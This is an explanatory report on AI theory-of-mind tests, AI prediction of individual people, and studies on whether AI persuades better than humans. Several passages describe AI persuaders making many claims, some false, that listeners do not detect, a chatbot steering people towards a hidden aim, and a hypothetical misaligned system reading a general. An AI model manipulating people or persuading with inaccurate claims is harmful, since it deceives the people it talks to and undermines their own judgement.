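*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) includes a task in which Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences in separate runs. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ___, and the right word is "popcorn". In the other, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ___, and the right word is "chocolate". GPT-4 completed both sentences correctly in all 1,000 attempts.

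A model could do this without considering Sam at all. It might repeat the label whenever a story mentions one, or assume that characters in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three versions in which Sam's belief is true. In the first, she looks inside before reading the label. In the second, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn and she believes it. He then swapped "popcorn" and "chocolate" in all four stories, so that a model could not succeed by favouring one word.

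This made eight stories with two questions each, and a model had to answer all sixteen correctly to solve the task. Someone guessing between the two words would do so once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tries. Even a model that got each answer right 95% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would solve only

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44%

of the tasks.

A research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 40 tasks. Half were like Sam's. In the other half, someone moves an object while another person is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the model has to predict where John will look for it. Kosinski tried all 40 tasks on 11 models. The smaller and older ones solved none, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. The comparison with children is rough, and probably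 unfair to GPT-4, because psychologists usually score children less strictly.

Those figures are now out of date. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes that models have reached the main milestones of child development on structured tests of this kind. But researchers can still design tests that models fail. A team led by Melanie Sclar built stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves things, and searched for the hardest ones. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got only 9% right on these, according to Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*.

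### The transparent bag

Kosinski posted the first version of his paper in February 2023, before he added the stories in which Sam is right. It reported that davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5, solved about 90% of the tasks. Within weeks, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had made small changes to two of them. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), the model gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag held chocolate even when the bag was made of clear plastic. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. Ullman also asked where Mark thought the cat was after moving it, and the model gave a 99% probability to the basket he had taken it from.

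Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. Its score is 99%, but it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski replied in later versions of his paper that Ullman had picked two tasks out of 40, and that a few failures cannot show how often a model succeeds. He added that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. It might not know what transparency implies, just as a child who has never heard of a regatta can fail an intelligence-test question about one.

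He seems to have been right about the transparent bag. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed that story in small steps and found that models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that stating this explicitly corrected many of the errors. But the explanation does not cover the versions in which Sam cannot read or in which Sam wrote the label.

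Kosinski's own improvements to the test also suggest that Ullman was right about the older model, davinci-003. Its score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the versions in which the character's belief is true. The same changes lowered GPT-4's score only from 95% to 75%.

Ullman had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find his changes trivial. But when Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tried altered stories of this kind on 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the people also failed on half of them. Failing such a story is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind than it first seemed.

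### Clever Hans and the question of memory

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a study in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wide range of theory-of-mind tasks. The models failed on deliberately difficult examples, and the researchers suggested that shallow shortcuts could explain the earlier successes. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist showed that it was responding to small movements its questioners made without noticing.

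One possible shortcut is remembering similar stories. Psychologists have published false-belief stories for four decades, so models have surely read many of them. Kosinski's stories were new, but new stories can follow familiar plots. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raised a similar concern in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, the journal that had published Kosinski's final version. They suspected that the sudden jump in scores came from explicit training on such tasks. A model trained this way would tend to attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story had the familiar structure, even if the container was transparent. Before anyone credited models with a theory of mind, they wanted tests with radically different structures and several kinds of evidence that agreed.

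Kosinski had already answered part of this objection in his paper. In his account, models pick up the ability from reading similar stories, as children seem to from hearing about people who know different things. He also argues that a memorised ending would be little use in the altered and reversed versions unless the model could adapt it. This is a fair reply to the charge that having read such stories disqualifies a model, but it leaves open whether the model learned about beliefs or about this type of story.

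### Hints, irony and horrible curtains

A false-belief task tests only a small part of how people understand each other. Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, with 15 sessions per test for each model, and compared the results with those of about 50 people per test.

People and models both got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony, while the other two models were worse. GPT-4 was also better than people at taking hints, such as understanding that a friend who calls the room hot wants someone to open the window. Its lead was clearest on the "strange stories", which ask why a character says something that isn't literally true.

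GPT-4 did badly only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people on such questions and GPT-3.5 got almost all of them wrong, but LLaMA2, the weakest model on the other tests, was almost perfect.

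GPT-4 had identified that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It could draw the conclusion but usually did not state it when first asked, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported claims.

LLaMA2 succeeded because the speaker in the standard test never knows, which gives full marks to any model that always assumes ignorance. The researchers wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker did know, and others that gave no clue. LLaMA2 answered both kinds in much the same way. GPT-4 told them apart, as people did, so the original scores had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

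Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training. That can't fully explain its scores, because Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for each published test, and GPT-4 did about as well on these, though they followed the same logic as the old ones. GPT-4 did worse than people on *ToMBench* (2024), a set of eight tests that its makers wrote from scratch. It averaged 75.3% and people averaged 85.4%, although it beat people on the false-belief task.

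### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Adults also keep track of what people think about each other's thoughts. Psychologists call "I think that you believe that she knows" third-order because it nests three mental states. Most adults can follow at least five. Linch's plotting generals face this kind of problem when each guesses what the others expect of the others.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven short stories about ordinary situations such as office rivalry and an affair. Each story came with true-or-false statements about what the characters thought, from the second order to the sixth. Over 29,000 British adults judged one statement each. The researchers tested GPT-4 in January 2024, so this result is also older than its publication date suggests.

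| Order | Adults | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 96% | 100% |
| Third | 93% | 95% |
| Fourth | 82% | 73% |
| Fifth | 98% | 82% |
| Sixth | 82% | 93% |

GPT-4's lead over the adults at the sixth order attracted the most interest, because those sentences are the hardest to hold in mind, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers presented only 14 statements at each order, each in four ways, making 56 answers. GPT-4 got 52 right and the adults 46, a gap that two difficult statements would be enough to produce. The adults' lead at the fifth order was statistically significant.

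For each statement, the researchers compared GPT-4's answer with the majority answer of about 50 adults, which is usually right more often than a typical adult's. Across all orders, GPT-4 scored 89% and the adults 90%, so the safest reading is a tie.

Street and colleagues suggest that long nested sentences may strain people's memory but not the model's. If so, the sixth-order questions partly measure the ability to follow grammar. People who fail them on paper might still keep track of equally layered thoughts among their own friends.

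### The same answers by a different route

Kosinski argued from his first results that either the tests are valid and models have a theory of mind, or models lack one and psychologists should rethink tests they have trusted for decades. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, think the dispute persists largely because researchers mean different things by "having" a theory of mind. Some mean giving the answers people give, while others mean reaching those answers by the kind of reasoning people use. Both camps can be right, because most of the successes are evidence about answers, and critics design their tricky examples to test the reasoning.

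They propose a way out of the dilemma by imagining a robot. Psychologists put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would be just as valid for chimpanzees as before.

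Hu and colleagues also warn of "training away". Companies can use the questions researchers send to their models to train later ones. A later model may then stop failing a published test because it has learned those examples, even though its method hasn't changed. On the other hand, very contrived stories may test general reasoning more than the ability to understand minds.

Researchers can now examine some of this reasoning directly. Sahin and colleagues studied two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They copied the output of one small component at a time from the model's run on one story into its run on another, then checked whether the answer changed. One group of components signalled whether a character's belief no longer matched the facts. A later group used that signal to retrieve the answer.

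The same components did this even when the story contained no beliefs. They responded to a photograph that no longer matched the scene, and to computer code in which one list keeps its old values after another changes. Adding the signal from photograph stories to belief stories shifted the model's answers at least as much as adding the signal from belief stories did. The model had apparently learned to detect any out-of-date record, including a belief.

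This counts against the idea that models have merely memorised the old stories, since memorising a story about a marble would not help with computer code. It also suggests that these models work somewhat differently from people. Part of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs, though scientists still debate how specialised it is. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that models also have some mechanisms specific to beliefs, and much larger models may work differently.

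For Kosinski's warning, whether models answer correctly matters more than how they reach their answers. He cites Alan Turing's view that, for practical purposes, it makes no difference whether a machine has such an ability or only behaves as if it does. A man who loses his savings to a chatbot is harmed just as much if it predicted his behavior in an inhuman way. Knowing how a model reaches its answers does still help show where it will go wrong. A mechanism for spotting outdated information would help a model keep track of what someone has not yet heard, but would be less useful for telling whether she is embarrassed or bluffing.

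### Outguessing an opponent

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models play two games where success depends on predicting someone else, rather than observe characters in a story. ("Mentalization" is another word for using a theory of mind.) They compared 2,099 runs of models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek with 251 people.

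In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to check. The employee gains by shirking only if the employer doesn't check. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that learned from their choices and took into account what they might expect it to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.545 and GPT-5 scored 0.533, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 scored 0.371 because it shirked in nearly every round.

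When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its score rose to 0.556, matching the human score. Testing it with only the ordinary prompt would have badly underestimated its ability.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps about the player. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, while GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 was also better than people at working out how deeply its opponent was reasoning.

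This is the best evidence so far that a model can use predictions about an opponent to choose its own moves, and GPT-5 was already a year old when the study appeared. But the models could see the last ten rounds in writing and take as long as they liked, while people had to remember them and choose within three or four seconds. People also thought they were playing another person, when the opponents were programs following set rules, so doing well depended on finding the pattern in a program's moves.

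### Why a living person is harder

These studies leave little doubt that models can represent a mistaken belief and use it to predict what someone will do. They are much weaker evidence that models understand people better than people do, because adults get nearly every ordinary false-belief task right and a model can hardly beat them. Children find these tasks hard partly because they have to set aside what they themselves know. Strachan and colleagues point out that a model with no viewpoint of its own may not face that difficulty. If so, passing would be weaker evidence of other social abilities in a model than in a child.

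Written tests also supply the details that matter and a question about them. But someone telling a chatbot about trouble at work might mention thirty things and leave out that she has already resigned. Nobody asks the chatbot what she believes about her boss, so it has to notice that the question matters and then act on the answer.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested that last step with 200 simulated encounters. In one, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" If only the listener knows that the handle is broken, the listener should say so. If both know it is broken, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window will open anyway. GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that did not fit what the two people knew. It was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and GPT-5's results in the games suggest that newer models would do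 better. But the study shows that a model can do well on theory-of-mind questions and still not act on that knowledge.

A real person also reacts to attempts to understand her. She may hide what she thinks, or change her mind because of the chatbot's last remark, and there is no written answer to check a guess against. But conversation is easier than a puzzle in one way, because the chatbot can ask her what she means. Street and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to real dialogue. To find out whether a model understands someone better than her friends do, researchers would have to let both talk to her, record what each predicts she will do, and compare those predictions with what she does.

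## Whether models can read and predict particular people

The UK AI Security Institute ran a simpler contest, with strangers instead of friends. In its conversation game, one player answers questions about a personal fact and either tells the truth or lies. People and 35 language models then read 5,060 of these conversations and guessed the fact. People were right 53% of the time and the best standard models about 57%. An open model specially trained for the task reached up to 74%.

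The meaning of these scores depends on how often a random guess would be right. If each fact had two equally likely answers, guessing would score 50%, so people barely did better than chance and the best standard models did only a little better. If each had four equally likely answers, guessing would score 25%, and both people and these models would seem to read people well.

Take the case of two answers. A small edge can grow if someone guesses many times and goes with the majority. For a model that is right 57% of the time and makes 101 independent guesses, the chance that at least 51 are right is

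Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.57ᵏ × 0.43¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 92%

The same calculation gives about 73% for a person who is right 53% of the time. The specially trained model, which is right 74% of the time, would need only seven guesses to reach 92%.

Real guesses about one person are not independent, though. If a woman's hesitant way of writing makes her sound like a liar, it will probably mislead the model in every conversation with her. In the extreme case, a model always reads 57% of people correctly and always misreads the other 43%. The majority answer from its 101 guesses about each person is then right for 57% of people, no better than a single guess.

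The advantage in accuracy is more dependable across many people than with one person. Someone guessing one fact about each of a million customers would get about 40,000 more right at 57% accuracy than at 53%. That could be worth a lot to an advertiser or a scam gang. It would be much less useful to a misaligned system that has to read one general correctly on the first attempt.

The jump to 74% suggests that standard models do not use much of the information in a conversation, so testing only standard models would underestimate what a determined developer could build. But the training may partly have taught the model how people lie in this game, which would help less with reading a job applicant or a patient.

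Someone who reads a finished conversation also can't ask questions. The institute ran live games with 16,000 people in which AI systems could ask them. The players had an incentive to withhold their information if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the systems "superhuman" at getting secrets out of people in these games, but she gave no score for human players, so it is unclear how much better the systems were. A system that chooses its own questions doesn't have to be very perceptive, because it can keep asking until the answer is obvious.

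### Telling who is lying

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that people detect deception barely better than chance, and that programs trained to analyse the wording of statements now reliably do better.

A general-purpose chatbot can still be very bad at detecting lies. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. Its accuracy was highest, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, and it tended to believe them. When people were asked whether they had cheated, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. On interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic.

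A model can score that far below a coin flip by labeling nearly everyone a liar. Suppose 10 out of 100 interviewees cheated, and a model labels 90% of the cheaters and 90% of the honest people as liars. It is right about nine cheaters and nine honest people, and wrong about the other 82. Newer models may well do better, but any lie detector faces this difficulty when most people are honest, as most job applicants presumably are.

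*Looking Into The Past* (2026) tested whether programs could spot deceptive messages in a game where players hide their roles from each other. A language model did better when it could read the earlier conversation, but older kinds of text classifier did not. Friends have years of earlier conversation to draw on, and a chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations would have some too.

Models may help liars more than they help the people being lied to. In the adversarial study, people and a language model rewrote statements to fool a trained lie-detection program. The model was better than people at making lies sound true, but it failed to make true statements sound like lies, which people managed to do. The paper links both results to the model's tendency to default to the truth, which makes even the lies it rewrites read like honest statements.

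### What users give away

Most people who talk to a chatbot aren't hiding anything, and they reveal more than they mean to. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how much a model could infer about simulated users from 240 computer-generated conversations about mental health. On average, the model inferred nine facts about each user, out of about 21 that the researchers were looking for. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it got about seven facts right per conversation.

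The model scored 80.4% on demographic and economic facts and 74.6% on mental health. Among the facts it often tried to infer, it did worst on how often the user got social or emotional support, which a close friend would probably know. Only 39.6% of its first guesses about this were right. The simulated users also disclosed some facts much more often than people did in HOPE, a collection of counselling conversations, so the figure of seven facts per conversation may be too high for real users.

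Models can also infer personal details from real people's posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", which points to Melbourne because the city is known for this unusual way of turning at a junction.

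The study counted a model's answer as right if it agreed with human readers, who had studied the profiles and could search the internet, so it could not have shown a model doing better than careful people. It found that one model nearly matched them at about a hundredth of the cost, which makes it practical to profile people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to study.

Personality is harder to infer than a home town. Psychologists have long counted different kinds of words, such as pronouns and emotional terms, to learn about the writer. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) cites a combined analysis of more than 85,000 people in which these counts explained only about 5% of the variation in personality.

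Language models can do better when allowed to ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), a GPT-4 chatbot talked to people and then estimated their scores on five broad personality traits. When the chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, its estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.44 on average. When it kept the conversation more natural, the correlation was 0.22. Squared, these correlations correspond to about 19% and 5% of the variation in questionnaire scores.

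The Facebook friends in Kosinski's 2015 study reached 24%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and questionnaires, but a chatbot that interviews a stranger seems to get fairly close to what a friend knows, while one that only chats falls far short. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Companies have begun to sell judgements of this kind. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that in November 2026 the New York start-up millionways launched Thorsten-4, which builds profiles from material such as interview transcripts and emails and simulates how someone might respond in different situations. Its claimed 90% accuracy means little unless we know how accurate a crude guess would be. If nine out of ten new employees stay for a year, a program that predicts everyone will stay is 90% accurate without using any information about individual employees.

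### Ten million choices

News reports about machines that predict people are often about groups. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* reported that the model had predicted how 600 people would answer personality questions before any of them answered. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli scientists*, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had developed a way to make such questionnaires from any English text. One questionnaire came from an oven manual. GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers. It could predict that people who love parties usually like meeting strangers without being able to predict whether a particular woman likes either.

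Centaur comes closer to predicting individuals. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes it as a model meant to predict human behaviour in any task that can be put into words. Binz, Schulz and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur reads an experiment's instructions and everything one participant has done so far, then predicts that person's next choice. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than psychologists' own models did.

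Critics replied that Centaur fits the data without explaining them. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur recalled up to 256, far more than it would if it worked the way people do.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed or replaced the instructions that told Centaur what the task was. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. One likely reason is that a person's earlier choices are a good predictor of the next one. If someone has pressed the left button eight times in a row, "left" is a good guess whatever the game is about.

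A company that only wants to predict a customer's next click may not care whether its model explains anything. But a model that relies on her past choices without explaining them would predict less well when her situation changes, because those choices are then a weaker guide to the next one. The same problem arises in predicting whether an official will break with a minister he has served for years. That decision is also very different from the small choices in laboratory games that make up most of Centaur's training.

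### Copies of real people

Researchers have tried to predict individuals more broadly by building "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person. The twins chose the same answer as the people they imitated about 69% of the time.

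People don't always agree with themselves, however. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. The usual headline figure divides one by the other:

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 85%

Twins given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure, 14 points lower than twins based on two hours of conversation.

A larger set of tests found weaker results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues built digital twins from people's answers to hundreds of questions and compared the twins' answers with those people's own in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were 75% accurate, but twins built only from basic demographic facts were just as accurate. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences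 between people.

A twin can have high accuracy and a low correlation. Suppose everyone rates a product 3, 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A twin that always answers 4 is never off by more than one point, a quarter of the scale, so it is at least 75% accurate when accuracy is measured by closeness, even though its answers don't distinguish people who rated the product 3 from those who rated it 5. The detailed information did raise the correlation, so the full twins captured a little about the particular people they were modelling.

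Language models often give the typical answer. Lin (2025) warns in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* that they often miss the diversity of real human responses, and that their answers to moral questions are more extreme and less nuanced than people's. They also lack information about events after their training ended, which may have changed someone's mind.

Models can make people too sensible as well. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, presented language models with evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Without special instructions, large models changed their estimates of guilt roughly as probability theory recommends, which people often fail to do. One simple description of a stubborn person is

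new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief the evidence supports

where χ is the degree of stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the evidence supports 80%. With χ at 0.6 she moves only to 50%.

Large models could imitate such a juror when the researchers gave them the rule. To predict a real juror, a model would have to find out how stubborn she is and on which subjects. What she says in a conversation gives some evidence of that. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which a chatbot steered people towards a hidden aim. Language models that read the conversations could estimate fairly well how far people's beliefs had shifted, even without information about their personalities or values.

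### The estimate inside the network

A chatbot may also form an impression of its user that never appears in its replies. Researchers look for such impressions by "probing", which Lin defines as training a separate classifier to predict some property from a model's internal state. Andreas's readout of an article's author in the imaginary encyclopedia was such a probe.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for users in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They generated conversations with simulated users whose age, sex, education and social class they had chosen. They ran these through a version of Llama 2 and recorded its internal numbers. Then they trained a simple classifier for each trait. For education, such a classifier might compute

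p(university) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of internal numbers at some point in the conversation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The term w·h multiplies each internal number by its weight and adds up the results. If the classifier gives the right answer for conversations it wasn't trained on, the model's internal state must contain information about the user's education. Repeating the calculation after each message gives a running estimate. Researchers could look for a user's mood in the same way, provided they had conversations in which they knew how the user felt.

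A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers replace the state h with h + αw and see whether the model's answers change. A positive α moves the state towards "university" and a negative α moves it away. Kirk and colleagues used much the same technique to set how friendly their chatbots were.

In the dashboard study, when researchers changed the model's estimate of a user's social class, the model answered the same travel question with cheaper or more expensive suggestions. It was tailoring its advice to an estimate that the user had never confirmed and normally couldn't see. The researchers displayed the estimates beside the conversation and let 19 people watch and change them, which helped some of them notice biased answers.

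Llama 2 is old and small, and the four traits are crude. A stranger could guess most of them by looking at the user, but the model could use only the user's wording.

### Better than whom?

How models compare with people depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Getting a secret out of someone in a live game | Models ahead, according to Gausen |
| Guessing a fact from a finished conversation | Standard models slightly ahead, a specially trained one far ahead |
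| Working out how deeply an opponent reasons in a simple game | GPT-5 ahead, as Sohail and colleagues found |
| Inferring private facts from someone's posts | Close to careful human readers, and much cheaper |
| Judging personality | Fairly close to friends after a directed conversation, well behind after ordinary chat |
| Judging whether interviewees lied | An older chatbot far behind people |
| Predicting one person's answers to new questions | Twins well behind the person's own consistency |

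Models do best when compared with strangers who have only the same text. There is much less evidence that models understand someone better than her husband or an old colleague does, and neither digital twins nor Centaur provides any.

A scammer or a salesman usually starts as a stranger too, though, so a model could overtake him without knowing anyone that well.

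## Whether better understanding makes a system more persuasive

In text conversations, AI systems are already better than skilled strangers at changing people's minds. If Kosinski is right about the source of the danger, much of this advantage should come from understanding the people they talk to, and their influence should grow as that understanding improves. The evidence so far mostly supports another explanation, although nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question.

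### Debaters, canvassers and a handicapped machine

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or a model. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

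The first experiment compared leading models with 132 ordinary people, 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 champion debaters. The experts could research the issues in advance, practised on real people and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The models still moved opinion by about 14 points compared with the control group, 6 points more than the debaters, and no individual human did better than the AI.

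In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still trailed the AI by 4 points. The researchers also limited one version of the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, much like a human debater. The ordinary version wrote about 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI lost 4 points, which left it level with the coached debaters.

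Debating champions may be better at impressing judges than at persuading the public, so the third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The AI beat them by 6 points, even though they received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

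These sums are tiny, and they came out of a pound that the researchers had only just promised people. Someone who gives away an extra 20 pence of a windfall may be no easier to persuade to give up £200. The ratio is also rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, though it is much more certain that the AI had a larger effect than they did.

Most of the influence wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people from the first three experiments had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

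### More facts, faster

The handicapped AI's results help explain why the ordinary one won. Limiting the AI to short messages and slow replies cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

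The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people whose AI partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect it of making things up.

Insight into the listener seems to have mattered much less. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These methods draw more on an understanding of the listener than reciting statistics does, but they worked no better.

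Insight could still help a system persuade. The researchers had told the models in the first three experiments to persuade with information, because that had worked best in earlier research, so the contests never tested a model that tried to win by understanding its listener. The human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might have done better. Shorter messages also leave less room for sympathy as well as information. People felt about 7 points less understood by the handicapped AI, though their ratings of how much they had learned fell further, by about 12.

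Nobody knows why more claims persuade more. Each might add a little, or a long list may simply look like a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that more claims give the persuader a better chance of hitting on the argument to which this particular listener is most receptive. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument. The chance of hitting it at least once is then

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% with 12 claims

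1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 85% with 37 claims

A persuader who already knew which argument would work would need to make only that one. If this explanation is right, making many claims can substitute for understanding the person, and understanding should matter most when there isn't room for many claims, as in a text message or thirty seconds with a minister.

### What personal data adds

A more direct test is to give the same model personal information about some listeners but not others. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) included this test in a study of 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring the conversation to the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. Extra training in persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more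 so, but both methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar result from other research. AI could persuade people to moderate their political views, but highly customised messages did no better than a single basic argument.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found more support for tailoring in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4 in short, timed rounds. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, sex, education and political party. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds than an ordinary human opponent of leaving the participant closer to its side. In other words, when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about

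1.81 / (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%

of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over people was small enough to be chance. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better for having them.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' study was much smaller, and its margin of error runs from 26% to 161% higher odds, so GPT-4's true share of wins could have been anywhere from 56% to 72%. Its main comparison was also between GPT-4 with the facts and people without them. Kosinski's warning depends on how much the facts improved GPT-4, which a study of 900 people spread over four kinds of debate can estimate only roughly. A small benefit from tailoring would fit both studies.

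The format may also affect how much personal information helps. A timed debate leaves room for only a few arguments, so it helps to pick the right ones, whereas the models in the Science study could keep producing facts. In an open conversation, people also tell the model what they think and why. A model with no prior information about them can then respond to their reasons, as GPT-4 did with believers in conspiracy theories, and knowing their age and party adds little.

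These studies also don't test the kind of understanding Kosinski has in mind. A file that gives someone's age, education and party describes millions of people equally well. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment that came slightly closer, in which ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when it tailored them to the reader's psychology. That is still much less than a chatbot could learn about someone from two years of conversation.

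### A listener who can't be charmed

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuader needs to work out what the listener believes and wants. They define "planning theory of mind" as using an understanding of someone's beliefs and motives to plan how to change them. False-belief tasks don't require this planning.

In their game, the persuader has to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policies. Each policy affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener is missing four. Two of the missing facts, on their own, would lead the listener to choose the persuader's policy, but learning all four would lead it to prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to reveal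 the right two facts and withhold the other two.

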